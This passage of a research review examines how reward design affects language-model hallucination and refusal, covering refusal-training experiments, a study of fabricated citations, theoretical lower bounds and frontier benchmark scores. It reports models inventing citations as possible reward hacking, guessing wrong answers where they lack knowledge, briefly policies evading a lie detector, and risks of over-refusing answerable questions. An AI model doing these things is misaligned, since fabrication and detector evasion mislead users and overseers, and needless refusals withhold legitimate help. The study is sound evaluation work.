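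OpenAI's o3-mini created unanswerable problems by altering answerable ones, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases a number, and the solver must work out which one from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting point, so it has no single solution. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

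Song and colleagues call this loss of appropriate refusals the "hallucination tax". Standard training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases, and afterward three of the four models refused fewer than one in ten unanswerable questions on every test. The models had been rewarded only on ordinary problems, where saying "I don't know" never earned anything, and they carried the habit of answering over to unanswerable questions.

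The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and give 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. Each cell shows the result of standard training followed by the result with this mixture. The first two columns give refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last two give accuracy on answerable ones.

| Model | Altered maths problems | SelfAware (factual) | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
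|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5 billion | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The questions in the SelfAware column, such as where all aliens are located, have nothing to do with mathematics, yet training on altered maths problems made the three larger models refuse most of them. Learning to refuse can therefore spread to ungraded questions, just as the habit of guessing did.

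However, the comparison cannot show whether the models refused the right factual questions, because all the answerable tests are maths and science problems. A model that refused anything that didn't look like a well-posed maths problem would also score close to 100% on SelfAware, but it would wrongly refuse simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. Testing the models on answerable factual questions would show whether they refuse appropriately or have replaced hallucinations with unnecessary refusals.

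The reward does give some reason to refuse hard but answerable problems. Let u be the model's estimate that a problem is unanswerable, and let q be its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q, so refusing is better when

q < u / (1 − u)

If the wording gives no clue, u is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.11. A model trained this way should give up on problems it could solve one time in ten, even if all of them have solutions.

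Learning to refuse may not explain the lower AMC scores, because the smallest model lost 10 points there while hardly learning to refuse. The test has only 40 problems, so much of the drop may be noise. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations to the training problems were faulty, and some of those problems may still have had an answer.

### Fake citations

In several experiments described in earlier sections, training exploited what the grader missed. Some policies evaded a lie detector, and some long answers lost their detail. The researchers knew the reward and could see what it overlooked. It is harder to show that the same thing happened to released models.

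Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for reward hacking in references, which raters may reward without looking them up. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model, then put 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve open models. The models came from different stages of training, starting with base models trained only to predict text.

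A third of the questions asked for well-known sources, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for sources that don't exist. To check that the last group didn't exist, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and then compared the closest matches by meaning.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Some of that difference could reflect a demand for longer answers, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for similar length without citations. The request for citations still had an additional effect of 28.4 points with a corrected analysis and 12.6 with the registered one.

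Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest. Confirming this would have tied the results most closely to incentives, because a model that invents references only because it cannot recall real ones should behave similarly for obscure and non-existent sources, since it can produce neither. The prediction failed, and with three more models in the analysis, the estimated effect was slightly negative. The enlarged study had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so the null result is some evidence against one.

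Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources exist. It preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A careless grader would therefore reward the behaviour, but this doesn't show that such a grader caused it, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will also supply citations on request, whether or not it knows any.

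Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right because the study never varied the reward, as a causal test would require. The fabrication rates may also be too high, because the language model that checked references by web search sometimes failed to confirm real works. The experiment by Song and colleagues is smaller in scope but gives better evidence on the causal question, since it changed the graded questions and measured the effect elsewhere.

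### What the lower bounds prove

Even if all three premises were true, a model could avoid errors without making new ones elsewhere. If it refuses a question it would have got wrong, it loses no correct answers. It can do this without learning new facts, as long as it recognises which questions are beyond it.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a minimum rate of hallucination for certain facts, and people often take it to mean that no training can eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in a 2025 preprint by relating the task of generating true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

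Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The training text has distribution p and contains no errors. The base model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its hallucination rate h is the total probability it gives to E. Now use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Test it on a mixture, half drawn from the training text and half drawn evenly from E. If it misclassifies a share e of the mixture, then

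h ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

The calibration error δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to the set A of accepted statements and A's share of the training text.

The proof is short. The classifier can accept a false statement or reject a valid one, and 2e is the sum of the two error rates:

- **False statements accepted.** Each has a model probability above 1/|E|, so their share of E is at most the total probability the model gives them.
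- **Valid statements rejected.** Their share of the training text is at most δ plus the probability the model gives to everything outside A. That probability covers the remaining false statements and at most |V| valid ones, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less.

Adding the two gives 2e ≤ h + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound. If the model misclassifies 10% of the mixture and the other terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates is false.

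Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects them to names. Here, the bound depends on the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next question concerns a fact the model has never seen. With N training examples and at least 99% probability,

h ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

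For birthdays, |E| is 364, the number of wrong dates for each person. If 20% of the examples are singletons, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the hallucination rate is at least 18%. If N is one million instead, this lower bound drops to about 8%. The popular summary that a model must hallucinate on at least 20% of such facts therefore holds only for very large datasets. A calibrated model can get close to the bound.

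These results explain why base models invent facts even when their training text is accurate. They reveal little about a model after reinforcement learning, because δ is then no longer small. Suppose the training text contains answers to 90% of questions and "I don't know" for the rest. A model that outputs "I don't know" every time never hallucinates, but its δ is 0.9, so the lower bound is negative and places no limit on the model.

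Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models." Their example is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It makes no errors, but it would be of little use as a chatbot. They also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

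"Calibrated" in the 2024 title refers to how closely the model's output matches the training text. The confidence rewards in earlier sections are meant to produce a different kind of calibration, in which the model's stated probabilities are accurate. A model can state accurate probabilities and still have a large δ, so the theorem doesn't show that those rewards must fail.

Abstaining on facts with no pattern loses almost no right answers. A guess at an unseen birthday is right once in 365 tries on average, so refusing 1,000 such questions loses fewer than three right answers. But real models have also half-learned many facts, and for those the loss depends on how well a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

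### Does caution transfer to other questions?

Nobody can grade every kind of question in training, so removing hallucination requires a model to apply what it has learned about its own limits to new subjects. Wu and colleagues, who derived their reward from a distribution of user thresholds, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths alone and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. They conclude that the skill of judging one's own answers transfers separately from knowledge.

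That is encouraging, but matching those models on SimpleQA may be a low bar. In the *BAS* experiments, all twelve models tested on SimpleQA would have done better by always stating 0% confidence. Calibration error is also a weak test for a model that knows very little. A model that is right on 5% of questions and always reports 5% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify the right answers.

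He and colleagues provide a more informative test of transfer. They trained on maths problems and HotpotQA, which supplies the relevant paragraphs, so training never tested recall from memory. They then tested two benchmarks that require it: SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and AA-Omniscience, a set of hard questions on subjects such as law, health and business. The measures are the same as in the earlier RLEC table. Each cell gives accuracy when the model must answer, then the shortfall below the required accuracy, then the score.

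| Model and reward | SimpleQA-Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, correctness only | 5.2% / 0.389 / −0.213 | 13.8% / 0.292 / −0.173 |
| 4 billion, RLCR | 4.8% / 0.396 / −0.094 | 15.6% / 0.229 / −0.004 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 4.8% / 0.381 / −0.107 | 14.2% / 0.259 / −0.048 |
| 30 billion, correctness only | 9.4% / 0.372 / −0.309 | 18.2% / 0.265 / −0.198 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 8.9% / 0.367 / −0.311 | 19.1% / 0.270 / −0.173 |
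| 30 billion, RLEC | 8.3% / 0.368 / −0.132 | 20.0% / 0.209 / −0.015 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger RLEC model's shortfall is almost the same as with the correctness reward. A model whose answers were right 9% of the time at every threshold would also have a shortfall of about 0.37. The RLEC model is right on 8.3% of questions when it must answer all of them, so choosing which questions to answer barely helped.

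Its score still rose from −0.309 to −0.132. The answers it gave were hardly more reliable, so the improvement must come mainly from giving fewer of them. By the definitions above, that resembles random abstention, which moves errors into refusals. But when a model knows so little, random abstention loses only about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it prevents, and most users would accept that.

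AA-Omniscience gives better evidence of transfer. The larger RLEC model was right 20% of the time when it had to answer everything. Its shortfall of 0.209 is what a model would have if about 30% of its answers were right at every threshold. The RLEC model had evidently learned to leave out some of its weaker answers, and did so on subjects its training never covered. RLCR showed no such benefit at 30 billion parameters (0.270, against 0.265 for the correctness reward), yet it did better than RLEC at 4 billion. These results are uneven and come from a single study, so it is too early to say which reward transfers better. Transfer was also incomplete in the original tests of Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, where the models were less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on the kind used in training.

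He and colleagues attribute errors on tests such as SimpleQA largely to facts the model lacks, which leave little room to separate questions it can solve from those it can't. This explains the low accuracy, but not why the model kept answering when the prompt required 90%, since a model that recognised what it didn't know could have refused nearly every question.

### Current frontier models

The best public comparison of the strongest models is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, the company that created the benchmark. It reports accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the three-outcome reward with λ = 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know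 the right one.

Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). These figures imply 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and 9 that it left blank or answered only in part. Even the most accurate model therefore has a hallucination rate of about 57%, meaning it guesses wrong on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

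Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they give fewer than five wrong answers per 100 questions. Large models can therefore decline to answer most questions they don't know the answer to, which RLEC's small models failed to do on SimpleQA-Verified.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. The published scores also imply an upper limit on the Gemini models' accuracy. The top three net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, and the lowest is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would exceed that score if its accuracy were above about 66%, so both Gemini models must give at least 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2 at its best setting. At that limit, they would also give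 about 10 fewer wrong answers, a good tradeoff for a user who minds an error more than a missing answer. The tradeoff is worse if their accuracy is lower.

The measures can diverge, as they did for two earlier Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported their results on the older version of the test in September. The counts of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

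| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

From Fable 5 to 5.1, right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. Someone who minds an error more than they value a right answer would prefer the older model. Fable 5.2 then gave more right answers and about half as many wrong ones. The new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so the change probably doesn't explain the improvement. On these questions at least, errors seem to have been removed rather than moved, and knowledge also improved by a large amount.

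Progress is just as clear over a longer period. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates at the time, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, Claude leads on accuracy and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates.

Mainstream rankings have begun to count hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues urged. In the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total and "non-hallucination" another 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of misses that are wrong answers rather than blanks, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 turned one of its nine blanks into a right answer. Accuracy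 would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But the 12 wrong answers would now be 12 of 20 misses instead of 12 of 21, so the hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and subtract 0.14 points, for a net loss of 0.04. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

These scores don't show how much reward design contributed, because companies rarely disclose the rewards they use and models differ in many other ways. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4's accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. Scores also depend on the amount of reasoning. Fable 5.2's net score rises from 64 to 67 across its three highest effort settings. To show that a reward lowered the hallucination rate, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the reward, and publish the right answers, wrong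 answers and refusals from both versions.
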